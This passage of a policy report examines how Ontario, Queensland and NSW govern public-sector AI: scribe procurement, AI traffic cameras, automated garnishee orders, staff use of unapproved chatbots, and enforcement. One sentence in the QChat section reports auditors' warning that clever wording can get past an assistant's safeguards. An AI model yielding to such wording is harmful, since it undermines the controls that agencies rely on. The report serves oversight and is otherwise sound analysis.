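4. **A minimum score for each essential quality.** A chatbot that often tells eligible people they don't qualify should fail, however cheap or easy to use it is.
5. **Documents before approval.** Someone who understands AI security reads the outside audit report and checks that it covers the product the agency is buying. If a supplier needs more time, the agency can give it a provisional place on the list but no access to personal data.
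6. **A right to retest.** The contract requires the supplier to announce major changes to the AI model and lets the agency repeat the tests.

Live demonstrations are practical. Canada Health Infoway, a national organisation that promotes digital health, used them in a scheme to give up to 10,000 clinicians a year's free use of an AI scribe. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an outside advisory group set the requirements and helped test the suppliers' products. The scheme drew on Ontario's earlier work, so Infoway could improve on it.

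The main objection to stricter tests is that outside audits are expensive, and small local suppliers may find them harder to afford than large foreign ones. Delay is also a problem, because most doctors in the national scheme found the scribes valuable, and some will use unapproved products if the government takes too long. In 2024, an unapproved transcription tool caused a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital when it sent notes containing patients' information to current and former staff.

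But testing accuracy takes fairly little work per user when one agency does it for thousands of users. If an evaluator needs ten minutes to check a note, 300 notes take 50 hours. Testing all 20 scribes this way would have taken about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That is little work for a programme with about 5,000 physicians, and suppliers would not have to pay for it.

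Governments can also rely on another regulator's checks. In April 2025, England's National Health Service told its organisations to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. But manufacturers of most Class I devices certify their own compliance, so registration does not replace independent tests. A participant in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting pointed out that scribes in Canada generally fall outside the rules for medical devices, which makes the buyer's tests even more important.

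Ontario began a much larger health purchase in July 2026, for a province-wide system of primary care medical records. Santis Health (2026), a consultancy, reports that the health ministry will again create a list of approved suppliers, working with Ontario Health and Supply Ontario. Nearly every primary care practice already uses electronic records, so a security flaw in the new system could affect far more patients than a flaw in one AI scribe. Supply Ontario promised minimum scores only for AI-related purchases, which may not include this one.

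## Checking systems and staff use after launch

Tests before a purchase cover one version of a product under conditions the tester chose. After launch the supplier updates the software, the public uses it in unexpected ways, and parliament may change the law. An agency monitors a system to check whether it still works as intended, and reassesses it to decide again whether to use it in its current form. In September 2025 Queensland's transport department was checking its AI traffic cameras every week but had never given them a full ethical assessment.

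### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

The department first used the cameras in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and AI from the company Acusensus looks for drivers holding phones and people without properly fastened seatbelts. If the AI flags a possible offence, an Acusensus employee checks the photograph. Two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office then decide whether to issue a fine.

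The Queensland Audit Office published figures for each stage in 2024:

| Who examined the cases | Cases examined | What went further |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 208.4 million | 1.3% went to the supplier's staff |
| Supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 5% went to the Revenue Office |
| Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 83% led to a fine |

The AI filtered out 98.7% of its 208.4 million assessments, and the process led to 114,000 fines, including some that officials later withdrew. The AI can assess the same photograph for more than one offence, so the number of assessments is not the number of cars.

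Only about 4% of the cases that the AI flagged led to a fine. The auditors explain that sending many cases to the supplier's staff lets people check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. Such a low rate would be a serious problem if the AI issued the fines, but innocent drivers aren't fined when a person catches the false alarm.

The supplier's employees rejected about 2.56 million cases in 2024, while the Revenue Office rejected about 23,000. The Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* leaves out the supplier's review in its short description of the process, in which suspected offences go straight to the Revenue Office. Drivers might reasonably want to know that a private company's staff see the photographs first, although software crops out irrelevant details beforehand.

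The transport department checks every week whether the AI's results agree with human assessments, and every quarter it goes over performance targets with the supplier. The Revenue Office also reports problems to the department, which passes them on to the supplier.

The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads had paid less attention to the wider risks. It relied mainly on privacy impact assessments, which also touched on security, discrimination and accountability. The first noted that people check each offence at three separate points and that drivers with a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt can provide evidence of it. The second (Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, 2024) found these protections still in place but described a high inherent privacy risk, because the cameras put much of the population under surveillance.

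The auditors concluded that without a full ethical risk assessment, the department could not know whether it had identified all the risks. A privacy review could easily miss whether the AI flags some people more often than others, for example because of their build or because a disability affects how they sit. Human reviewers would correct many of these errors, but they might also misread some of the same unclear photographs.

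### The department's reply

Sally Stannard, the head of the transport department, accepted the auditors' recommendations but pointed out that the cameras were older than the state's AI policy of September 2024. The department promised a FAIRA for the cameras by the end of 2025. It also promised central governance for all its AI systems, which it had no central list of. The Queensland Audit Office gives early 2027 as the target for finishing this work. The motoring website WhichCar reported that the transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, defended the existing safeguards and said the department was already acting on the recommendations.

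The age of the cameras explains well why there was no assessment before September 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for the following year. In December 2024 the department signed a $27.4 million contract extension with Acusensus, iTnews reported, and it was adding cameras. That was an obvious time to reassess them, but the policy was unclear about existing systems, so the department had no firm instruction to do so.

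### The same kind of camera in New South Wales

NSW began earlier, with a trial of phone-detection cameras from 1 December 2019 and full operation three months later, according to *Mobile phone detection cameras rolling out*, a page from the motoring organisation NRMA. Seatbelt enforcement followed in July 2024, after the state's AI Review Committee examined the project.

The two states' programmes compare as follows:

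| Check | Queensland | New South Wales | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules at launch | None | None for phones; a compulsory framework for seatbelts | Launch date |
| Review by an AI board | None | Yes, for seatbelts | Assurance regime and launch date |
| Full AI assessment | Not by September 2025 | Yes, for seatbelts | Launch date, then an unclear rule on existing systems |
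| People who check a case before a fine | Three | At least three | No real difference |
| Images with no offence | Deleted | Deleted, usually within an hour | Little difference |
| Checks during operation | Weekly audits and quarterly meetings with the supplier | Regular audits, and comparisons of complaints and other data | Each department's own practice |

Committee review is the clearest effect of the NSW assurance regime. Queensland had no central AI board to review its cameras, even if it had launched them in 2025. But NSW started using its phone cameras before the committee existed, much as Queensland started using its cameras before it had its policy. Comparing only the NSW seatbelt project with the Queensland programme may therefore overstate how effective the NSW regime was.

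AI rules contributed little to the safeguards that matter most to drivers in either state. Before the NSW phone trial, the state's Privacy Commissioner raised concerns about the role of contractors and advised Transport for NSW to keep as few images as possible and to crop or pixelate them, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW. This was more than two years before the AI framework became compulsory. Transport for NSW later wrote privacy protections into the seatbelt contract too, and the Audit Office of NSW reports that the department may blur the faces of people in the car.

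Deleting images is an important safeguard because the cameras point at people's laps, which has led to accusations of "upskirting". CarExpert's *Which Australian states and territories use mobile phone cameras* quotes Transport for NSW as saying it permanently deletes images rejected by the AI, typically within an hour.

But deleting the images also destroys evidence of offences that the AI missed, so nobody can later check whether it overlooks phones more often in some kinds of car. A department can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample for a few days, with the faces blurred, and having people check it. The sample could be tiny compared with the more than 100 million trips that the NSW cameras can scan.

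### A proposal to remove the human check

WhichCar reports that Transport for NSW has proposed dropping human verification, so the AI's result would lead directly to a fine. The proposal had not yet gone to the government for discussion. Critics compared it with Robodebt.

Human reviewers rejected more than 15% of the seatbelt cases that the AI flagged in NSW, WhichCar also reported. The news story *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* gives the figures as 85,328 flagged cases and 72,104 fines in the first year, a difference of 13,224. Without human review, and with the same AI settings, the people in those cases would presumably have received fines.

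These numbers are unreliable. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026), summarising an NRMA report, gives 126,728 camera-detected seatbelt offences in 2024–25, apparently the same year. The lower figure may cover only part of that year. The 15% is also very close to the share that Queensland's Revenue Office rejects after the supplier's staff have removed most of the false alarms. If the NSW figure leaves out a similar earlier stage, the AI's own error rate is much higher than 15%, and removing every human check would be far more dangerous than that figure implies.

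The department could set the AI to flag only the clearest cases, but that would work better for some offences than others. According to Xinhua, 88% of the camera-detected cases involved a seatbelt worn incorrectly and 12% involved no seatbelt at all. It is probably harder to tell from a photograph whether a belt is worn correctly than whether it is worn at all.

Drivers can ask for a review or go to court, but each one has to notice a mistake and decide that a $423 fine is worth contesting. NSW has not published how many camera fines officials later withdraw or courts overturn. Western Australia, which has a similar system, withdrew more than 2,000 of its first 53,000 or so fines (about 4%) because it had issued them incorrectly.

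Removing the human check would be a big enough change to require a new assessment under the NSW framework, and a high rating would send the project back to the review committee for advice. The law might be a bigger obstacle. Officials at Revenue NSW make the final decision on each camera fine, and the agency has already got into serious trouble for letting a computer make decisions about money.

### Revenue NSW and the problem of older systems

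In 2021 the NSW Ombudsman found Revenue NSW's automated garnishee orders unlawful. Some had emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people whose only income was welfare payments, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*.

Ordinary monitoring would probably not have caught this. The system was issuing orders quickly and in huge numbers, as its designers intended, so reports on speed and money recovered could have looked excellent. The fault was that the design did not have an authorised person consider each order. To find it, someone had to go back and check whether the law allowed that.

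A later audit found that Revenue NSW had not revisited its risk assessments for the garnishee system since 2023, although it had recently completed a general assessment of AI and automation risks and opportunities across the organisation. The auditors told the agency to have a current risk assessment for every AI and automation tool, and to write down how accurate it expected each one to be, by the following October.

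The second instruction may be more useful. One way Revenue NSW uses AI and machine learning is to identify vulnerable people and shield them from enforcement. Suppose the software misses one vulnerable person in ten. If nobody has written down what miss rate is acceptable, a manager can see that result every month without having to do anything about it.

The auditors also suggested that Revenue NSW reassess its tools against the principles in the state's AI framework, though they acknowledged that no rule required this. That appears to conflict with the NSW Department of Customer Service's 2024 statement that the framework covered existing systems. The Audit Office of NSW tried to reconcile the two positions in 2026. It wrote that agencies do not have to apply the framework retrospectively, but that they need to assess existing systems as part of their continuing oversight because the guidance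 requires them to use the framework throughout a system's life. In practice, agencies therefore have to assess old systems, but an official who read only the first half of the explanation could easily miss this. The auditors recommended that agencies assess all the AI that needs it by 30 June 2027.

Many rules call for reassessment when the system changes. They work well for a chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model, but badly for old software that nobody modifies, because its use and the people it affects can still change. The garnishee system could have stayed the same while the state sent it more debts, or while more of the debtors came to depend on welfare.

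Having each assessment expire after two or three years would deal with this, because the agency would have to look at the system again even if nothing obvious had happened. At 15 minutes per tool, repeating the first 16 questions of the NSW assessment for all 357 AI tools that auditors counted in 2025 would take about 90 hours, which weakens the usual objection that reassessment is too much work. The few tools with a high rating would need, and deserve, much more time.

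### Ontario staff and 400 AI websites

Assessments, review boards and purchasing tests all begin with a project, so they don't cover an official who simply opens an AI website. For example, she might paste an applicant's medical history into a free chatbot and ask whether the applicant qualifies for a benefit. This is much the same use as the riskiest version of the application chatbot, but there is no assessment, contract or record that anyone else will see.

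The Auditor General of Ontario found that 12,000 of the province's roughly 55,000 public servants visited about 400 AI-related websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft Defender, a security product, gave 244 of the sites a score of five or lower out of ten, which the auditor treated as unsafe or unsecured. About 15% of these low-scoring sites also had inappropriate content unrelated to work.

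The 244 sites are about 60% of the total, but the share of visits that were unsafe could be higher or lower, because a site that one person opened by accident counts as much as one that thousands used every day. The auditor did not report that anyone had leaked personal information through these sites, but the ministry in charge would have had trouble detecting a leak. It could see which sites staff visited and how much they uploaded, but not whether an upload contained a health card number or a press release.

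Ontario's approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, had been available to all staff since October 2024, with a feature that keeps their data private and out of AI training. But it accounted for only 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites, and the other 94% was on unapproved sites. The ministry tracked these figures but set no target and did not analyse why so few people used the approved tool. Staff could also bypass Copilot Chat's data protection by opening it in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government accounts.

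The province launched a course on the responsible use of AI in January 2024, but by August 2025 only 3% of staff had completed it. The auditor thought the course was good, but it was optional.

The ministry could also be slow to act on a known risk. In early 2025, reports appeared of privacy and security problems at one AI website. The federal and British Columbia governments blocked the site in February. Ontario warned its staff that month but did not block the site until March.

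### What Ontario has fixed

The ministry told the Auditor General of Ontario that it has since blocked high-risk AI websites and is setting up regular reviews to find others. It also says about 23,000 people, roughly 42% of staff, now use Copilot Chat each month. The auditor has not yet verified either statement.

The second figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the earlier 6%, which was a share of use. An official who asks Copilot one question a month and otherwise uses an unapproved site counts as a Copilot user. Repeating the original measurement would show whether staff have really switched.

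Other fixes are less advanced. The ministry is still working out how to make sure everyone takes the training and is evaluating ways to deal with the browser problem.

Blocking is probably the most effective of these measures, since it doesn't depend on 55,000 people remembering a course. But staff can still photograph a document with a personal phone and upload it to a blocked site, which the ministry's software will not detect. They have less reason to do this if the approved tool is good, so complaints about Copilot Chat can point to a security risk.

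### QChat in Queensland

Queensland built its own AI assistant, QChat, which government staff use to draft letters, summarise documents and generate ideas. From its launch in February 2024 to June 2025, it had 18,950 active users and 383,000 conversations, according to the Queensland Audit Office. The transport department accounted for 3,020 of the users and 72,000 of the conversations.

An assistant run by the government allows for more control than a public website, and QChat has several layers of it:

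- Microsoft's underlying AI service has its own filters for harmful content.
- The state's digital department adds instructions that block risky requests and keep answers in line with government standards.
- Each agency can add further instructions, such as up-to-date facts about its own organisation.
- The digital department gives agencies a dashboard that summarises how their staff use QChat.

The transport department used only the layers that worked automatically. It had not written any instructions of its own, so QChat was more likely to give its staff outdated information. It had access to the dashboard but did not use it to look for problems. Few staff had taken the department's course on generative AI. In August 2024 a security assessment recommended an AI policy, staff training and a procedure for privacy breaches, but a year later the department had not put all of these in place.

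The digital department was partly at fault because it logged data on unsafe content but did not share it with the agencies, which made it harder for them to spot misuse. The auditors also warned that clever wording can get past an assistant's safeguards, so agencies can't rely on the built-in filters alone.

Monitoring QChat need not take much time. The transport department's 72,000 conversations come to about 150 a day. If each took about two minutes to read, one person could read a random sample of 50 a week in a couple of hours. Staff would need to know beforehand that their conversations might be read, and the reader would have to handle any personal information carefully. But a sample would show things that might be missing from a summary, such as an official asking QChat to decide a case.

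The transport department promised, in a reply recorded by the Queensland Audit Office, to have monitoring procedures and an education campaign in place by the end of 2025. A broader training programme was to follow by September 2026. The monitoring depended on the safety data from the digital department, which gave "Q2 2026" as its target. If that meant the second quarter of the calendar year, the data would have arrived months after the transport department's deadline.

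### 72 error-free reports in New South Wales

An unapproved AI tool at the NSW Housing Development Authority collated information into reports on housing proposals. After the Sydney Morning Herald reported that the tool had helped to "fast-track" hundreds of proposals, the government published a review on Christmas Eve. The reviewers checked 72 of the reports and found no errors, according to iTnews. They considered the risk to planning approvals low, partly because other officials check the proposals before anyone approves them.

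This is good evidence that the tool did not make mistakes constantly, but weaker evidence about the unchecked reports, which the opposition suggested could number in the hundreds. Even if the 72 were a random sample, reviewers could have found no errors in them with a true error rate of about 4%. At that rate, about 12 of 300 unchecked reports would contain a mistake. The reviewers sensibly recommended checking all the rest, and the planning minister, Paul Scully, accepted their recommendations.

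They also told the authority to remind staff of the rules and direct them to approved tools. They judged these tools better at this work than the unapproved one, so the employee apparently took a risk for a worse result. Blocking the site might have prevented that, but so might a short email explaining what the approved tools could do.

Confidentiality was also a concern. An employee could give a developer's confidential plans to an outside company and still produce a report with no errors. To rule out such a disclosure, reviewers would have to examine what the employee typed or uploaded and what the tool's supplier was allowed to keep.

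## Enforcing the rules on agencies

An agency that launches the application chatbot without the required assessment is unlikely to pay a fine or lose the chatbot. It is more likely that an auditor will notice a year or two later and recommend that the agency do the assessment. Privacy commissioners, ombudsmen, members of parliament and judges can also step in, but each has only some of the powers needed to make an agency comply.

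### How often NSW agencies skip the assessment

For its 2026 report, the Audit Office of NSW selected ten agencies that used AI the most or stood to gain the most from it, and examined 15 of their projects. The agencies had assessed 13 of these under the state's AI framework. The other two predated the framework, so no agency in this sample had skipped an assessment that the rules required at launch.

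That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a compliance rate for the whole government. Agencies with a lot of AI presumably have more staff who know the rules than a small agency buying its first chatbot. The choice of projects may matter too, because four of the ten agencies kept registers that listed only AI they had already assessed, and any project picked from such a register would pass automatically. Even a random sample of this size would leave plenty of doubt. If agencies skipped one compulsory assessment in five, there would still be about a 5% chance that 13 randomly chosen projects had all been assessed.

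The auditors also found that four of the 15 projects had no cyber security risk assessment. Only two projects lacked an AI assessment, so at least two of those four had completed the AI assessment but not the cyber security one. A completed AI assessment is therefore weak evidence that an agency has done the other checks.

Five of the ten agencies had no AI policy of their own. Some were writing or revising one, while others relied on the state's AI Ethics Policy. The auditors thought the state policy was too general, because each agency has to decide who reviews new uses and how staff report misuse. At an agency without its own policy, an employee who saw the chatbot giving wrong advice might not know whom to tell.

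The auditors also counted how many of the ten agencies had considered AI in the different parts of their governance:

| Part of the agency's governance | Agencies that had considered AI |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for AI systems | 10 |
| Staff training | 8 |
| Regular reports to senior managers | 7 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies and testing procedures | 4 |
| Procurement | 1 |

Every agency had made someone responsible for AI, but most had not changed the ordinary procedures that person would rely on. The low figure for procurement is worrying, given what Ontario's auditor found about how the province bought its AI scribes. It is not a breach, though, because NSW doesn't require agencies to adapt their purchasing rules for AI.

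The Audit Office recommended in 2025 that agencies adopt an AI policy. A year later, it found that half of the ten agencies had none, but it could only report this.

### The new NSW policy

The Audit Office of NSW dates the state's AI Operational Policy to July 2026. The policy replaced the Ethics Policy and is compulsory under the circular *DCS-2026-02 Use of Artificial Intelligence by NSW Government Agencies*. According to Gliddon, each agency must appoint an accountable official to oversee the policy internally and deal with the state's Office for AI. Agencies must also register every use of AI on a central platform.

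Neither Gliddon's account of the policy nor the auditors' description of the circular mentions a penalty for an agency that doesn't comply. An official who broke the rules could presumably face ordinary workplace discipline, but disciplining the official would not make the agency assess its chatbot.

The accountable official may change less than hoped, since all ten agencies in the audit had already assigned responsibility for AI. The central platform looks more useful for enforcement. If agencies use it properly, the Office for AI can search it for systems that lack a required assessment instead of waiting for an auditor, but it won't find systems that nobody registered.

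According to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*, the office sits inside Digital NSW, has an initial term of two years, and both leads the rollout of AI across the public sector and puts the assessment framework into practice. Officials whose job is to get agencies using AI may be reluctant to delay a popular project because a form is missing.

A compulsory policy may achieve little by itself, as the state's cyber security rules show. NSW agencies must report on their compliance with the Cyber Security Policy. According to the Audit Office of NSW, only 33% of the 71 agencies that reported for 2024–25 complied with the requirements for preventing incidents, and another 22% said a third party handled those requirements. Some agencies were at least four years from full compliance. When the auditors asked nine agencies for the evidence behind their ratings, four could not produce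 all of it.

Agencies may well do better on AI than on cyber security, because answering 16 questions about a chatbot is much easier than securing old computer systems. But years of reporting have mostly exposed the cyber security failures without ending them, and the AI rules could easily have the same result.

### What the parliamentary inquiry achieved

A committee of the state's upper house had asked for stronger central control two years earlier. Its report, tabled on 25 July 2024, made 12 recommendations, including public education campaigns and a consistent approach to governing AI, according to the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024). The committee also urged the government to appoint a Chief AI Officer and subordinate AI officers within agencies, InnovationAus reported.

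The government responded slowly and adopted a milder version of this. At first it agreed only to explore a central AI office. iTnews reported that the office opened more than a year after a review had recommended it, under Laura Christie, who already ran Digital NSW. The accountable officials introduced in 2026, two years after the committee's report, look much like the agency AI officers it proposed.

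A parliamentary committee's main power is to make officials answer questions in public. Much of what outsiders know about the NSW review committee comes from the March 2024 hearings and the written answers that followed. But an answer can be unhelpful. When Abigail Boyd asked about facial recognition, for example, she was told to ask the police.

### Ontario's Act and its missing AI regulations

Ontario has something that NSW lacks, a statute written specifically to regulate how public bodies use AI. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) covers provincial and municipal institutions, children's aid societies and school boards. It has been in force since 29 January 2025, the date set by the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). Through regulations, the provincial cabinet could require these bodies to:

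- tell the public how they use AI
- set up an accountability framework, with specified roles and records
- take particular steps to manage risks
- use a system only for specified purposes
- have a person oversee the system
- avoid uses that the regulations prohibit

The responsible minister could also set technical standards by regulation.

The Act covers a public body's use of publicly available AI as well as systems it buys or builds. A regulation could therefore address staff pasting applicants' details into a free chatbot.

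All these duties apply only to bodies and circumstances named in a regulation, and the government has not made one for AI. It filed two regulations on other subjects on 23 March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). In September, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the law's benefits for AI as conditional on the approval of regulations.

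Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) covers cyber security. Hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies must assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them, according to the province's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* web page. Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) requires school boards to give notice when they share a pupil's personal digital information with an outside company's software.

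These regulations will cover some uses of AI indirectly. A school board that sends pupils' details to an AI tutoring app has to notify families, and a hospital has to report a critical security incident whether or not the software involved uses AI. But neither regulation requires anyone to check that the app teaches correct arithmetic. The regulations do show that the government can write specific, binding rules for hospitals and schools.

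AI is also the only one of the Act's three subjects on which the minister cannot issue binding directives. On the other two, cyber security and children's technology, the minister can give public bodies orders without making a regulation.

Christopher Parsons, director of research and technology at the Ontario privacy commissioner's office, told a conference that the Act was "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). He also called it "a highly laudable effort". Both descriptions seem fair, since the list of possible rules is good but none of them applies yet.

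### What a breach of the Act would mean

Even with AI regulations, enforcement would be fairly weak. Ontario's Act contains no offences or fines. Under section 12, the Act creates no new duty of care that people could sue over, and under section 13, failing to comply does not affect the validity of a decision.

Suppose a future regulation requires a person to oversee the application chatbot, the agency ignores the requirement, and the chatbot turns away a woman who qualifies. She could not overturn the result just by proving that nobody oversaw the chatbot. She would need another ground, such as an error in applying the benefit rules, an unfair procedure or discrimination under the province's Human Rights Code. Those laws still apply, and they override the Act if they conflict with it.

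There is a reasonable case for section 13, because if a missing document could invalidate every decision involving a system, thousands of people might lose benefits that the agency had correctly granted. But the section also removes one of the strongest incentives for agencies to comply. A narrower version could have protected decisions in a person's favour while letting people challenge decisions against them.

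Ontario's cabinet directive sets binding AI rules for ministries, but the ministry behind the Document Verification Service fell short of them. Besides the inadequate tests, the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had bought a proprietary product that didn't reveal how it reached its decisions, although ministries are supposed to choose products that can describe their reasoning or confidence. She recommended better validation, the ministry agreed, and the project continued. One of her audit criteria was that the government should correct non-compliance with the directive, but the ministry had not decided who would track projects after their approval.

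### The commissioners' principles

Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, and its chief human rights commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, published their own principles for AI on 21 January 2026. They considered the guidance urgent because the government had not finished its regulations, according to Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*. Kosseim's office was already receiving complaints, including one from university students about AI software that monitored them during exams.

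The commissioners also wrote to the head of the provincial public service, comparing their principles with the cabinet directive. The letter, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, is polite and presents the two documents as complementary, but the principles are more demanding in several places:

| Subject | What the principles add |
|---|---|
| Testing | Systems must meet independent testing standards, so a supplier's assurances are not enough |
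| New uses | An existing system needs a comprehensive assessment before staff use it for something new |
| Unsafe systems | The institution should switch them off, temporarily or permanently, and review the harm |
| Automated decisions | People should at least be able to get a review, and to choose a human decision-maker when the risk is high |
| Staff who raise concerns | The institution should protect whistleblowers |

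An agency that followed the principles would have to test the chatbot on different groups of applicants and be ready to turn it off. Letting applicants opt for a human decision-maker would be a particularly valuable addition, because the directive's channel for questions about AI gives them no new right of appeal.

The principles are guidance, so breaking one is not an offence. But Kosseim told Global News that they were meant to remind institutions of existing obligations. The commissioners interpret the privacy and human rights laws when they investigate complaints, and a public body that had ignored their advice would find it harder to defend itself. In a decision about exam monitoring at McMaster University, the privacy office has already insisted on clear contracts with suppliers and on assessments before launch, according to Urosevic.

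The bill that created the 2024 Act also strengthened the privacy commissioner's powers. It amended Ontario's public sector privacy law to require institutions to carry out privacy impact assessments and gave the commissioner new powers to issue orders, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The last of these amendments took effect on 1 July 2025. The commissioner can now issue orders to an Ontario body that skips the privacy assessment for its chatbot, but can do much less about a chatbot that gives bad advice without collecting personal information.

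### NSW agencies rarely tell the public

The NSW privacy and information commissioners ran a broader check by hiring Deloitte to read two documents that state law requires agencies to have. An agency information guide describes how an agency's work and decisions affect the public, and a privacy management plan explains how the agency follows privacy law. Between May and June 2025, Deloitte looked for any mention of AI or automated decision-making in the documents of 119 bodies, including all 12 principal departments, ten universities and 51 councils.

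The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Desktop Review of Documented AI or ADM Use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025) reports these results:

| Result | Information guide | Privacy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI or automation directly | 3% | 1% |
| Mentions it indirectly | 1% | 12% |
| Doesn't mention it | 83% | 74% |
| Reviewers could not find the document online | 9% | 7% |
| Agency uses its parent department's document | 4% | 6% |

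Not one of the 119 bodies explained in either document how its use of AI or automation affected the public.

The reviewers chose the sample partly from the NSW Ombudsman's list of automated systems and from websites suggesting that a body might use AI. These bodies were therefore more likely than average to have something to disclose, so the percentages don't describe the whole public sector. A document that doesn't mention AI also doesn't prove a breach, because the law on information guides doesn't explicitly mention AI, and Deloitte read what was online without asking whether each body used it.

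Reviewers could not find guides for 9 percent of the 119 bodies, or about 11. This may be a clearer problem, because publishing a guide is compulsory.

The commissioners treated the results as a baseline and promised more guidance and support. That is a sensible first step when the law is unclear and nearly every agency has the same gap, but it is very mild. An agency that left its guide unchanged would face no penalty for now. Repeating the review in 2027 and naming the agencies that still disclosed nothing would take little effort and put more pressure on them.

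### What each outside body can do

A woman whom the chatbot wrongly turns away has several places to go, but they offer quite different kinds of help.

| Body | What it can do | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Examine records, test a sample of projects and recommend changes | The 15 NSW projects | Doesn't decide individual cases, and agencies can reject the advice |
| Privacy commissioner | Investigate the use of personal information and, in Ontario, issue orders | Exam monitoring at McMaster University | Has little to say about bad advice that involves no personal information |
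| Ombudsman | Take complaints, investigate and report publicly | Revenue NSW's garnishee orders | Generally recommends a remedy and cannot impose one |
| Legislature | Demand answers from officials and change the law | The 2024 NSW inquiry | The government decides which recommendations to accept |
| Court | Set aside an unlawful decision or order an agency to follow the law | Could have set aside a garnishee order that no authorised person had considered | Somebody has to sue |

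Ontario's human rights commission can also hold public inquiries and go to court, which suits a chatbot that treats one group worse than another.

Courts have the strongest remedy but depend the most on what the applicant knows. Someone whose bank account Revenue NSW had emptied could see that the money was gone, but couldn't see that no official had considered the order. If agencies don't disclose their automation, people may never learn that they have grounds to sue. An agency's breach of its internal AI policy probably wouldn't make a decision unlawful by itself, so an applicant would still have to find a fault in the decision.

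Auditors can find such faults without a complaint, but they work slowly. The Auditor General of Ontario published her report six months after her fieldwork ended, and her first follow-up is due two years after that. A supplier could replace the AI model behind a chatbot several times before the follow-up. Auditors also can't enforce their recommendations. Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's advice to give accuracy and security more weight.

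Fining agencies would not help much, because the money would move from one part of the government to another. Suspending a system until the agency has assessed it would be a more effective penalty, and Québec showed in 2025 that a central ministry can order public bodies to stop deploying a whole class of AI tools. But a suspension could hurt the public more than the agency. Switching off a hospital's sepsis detector because paperwork is missing could lead to deaths, whereas delaying a new chatbot would usually leave people with the paper form they already had. A government could therefore automatically block new systems that have not been assessed and decide case by case whether to suspend existing ones.

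## Fitting state rules to national ones

State and provincial agencies work alongside national governments that have their own AI rules. Australia's federal government negotiated a shared framework with the states, while Canada's wrote detailed rules only for its own departments. In the United States, the president wants Congress to override many state AI laws but leave in place those that govern states' own use of AI.

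### How the NSW scheme became a national framework

Australia's federal, state and territory digital ministers agreed to a national framework in February 2024, after months of work based on the NSW scheme, according to InnovationAus' *Ministers agree to national AI framework for government*. They released it that June. When NSW revised its rules later that year, its government described the state's safeguards as the foundation of the national model.

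The ministers borrowed the general approach more than the content. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) names the NSW self-assessment as an example of how to identify and document risks. But the ministers deliberately left out technical detail, so the national document has no equivalent of the NSW risk levels or the $5 million threshold. Its advice comes under five headings, or "cornerstones":

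- **Governance.** Agency leaders should know which AI uses they are accountable for, and the staff who run a service should lead its AI projects, with support from technologists.
- **Data governance.** Data should be reliable, accurate and representative.
- **A risk-based approach.** Agencies should assess each use separately, review the risks between phases of a project and plan for old systems. Governments should consider a review body for high-risk uses.
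- **Standards.** Governments should follow the relevant technical standards where practical.
- **Procurement.** Contracts may need to cover access to data, proof of testing throughout the system's life, and the supplier's help after an incident.

The rest of the framework applies the eight national AI Ethics Principles, which Queensland also uses in its written assessment.

### Whether the framework binds the states

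The framework does not bind the states. Governments "should consider" the cornerstones, and each writes its own policy to suit its laws and circumstances. *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Gallagher, Husic and Dib, 2024) contains a firmer commitment that governments would align their assurance with the framework. But ministers made that commitment, and their successors can drop it without changing any law.

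State bodies have mostly treated the national framework as advice. *Prompt action* (2024), from the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office, presents it as a governance template for the state's public sector. IPC NSW, the state's privacy and information regulator, "encourages" agencies in its *National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in government* to consider how the framework supports their existing duties. Queensland had no central review board in 2025, but this did not breach the framework, which only suggests considering one.

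Nobody enforces the national framework, but a state government finds it harder to ignore when its own auditor cites it in a public report. The Queensland Audit Office cited the framework's advice on reviewing risks between phases when it criticised the state's rules, and Queensland later told agencies to update their assessments at each new phase.

The framework has not made the results consistent. The application chatbot is still high-risk in NSW and mid-range in the Australian Capital Territory, and it gets no overall tier in Queensland. In 2026, NSW replaced its AI Ethics Policy and adopted the national principles. These principles give officials in different states a common list of concerns, but agencies that agree a chatbot must be fair can still disagree about how much testing is needed to show that it is.

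### The Commonwealth's own policy

Australia's federal AI policy doesn't apply to state agencies. Its second version took effect on 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). It binds most federal departments and agencies but exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence community. Corporate entities, which are federal bodies legally separate from the government, are encouraged but not required to follow it.

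Each federal agency must keep an internal register of the AI uses that the policy covers, name an accountable owner for each one, and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. It also needs a process for dealing with AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns. AI training is compulsory for all staff, whereas Ontario's course was optional.

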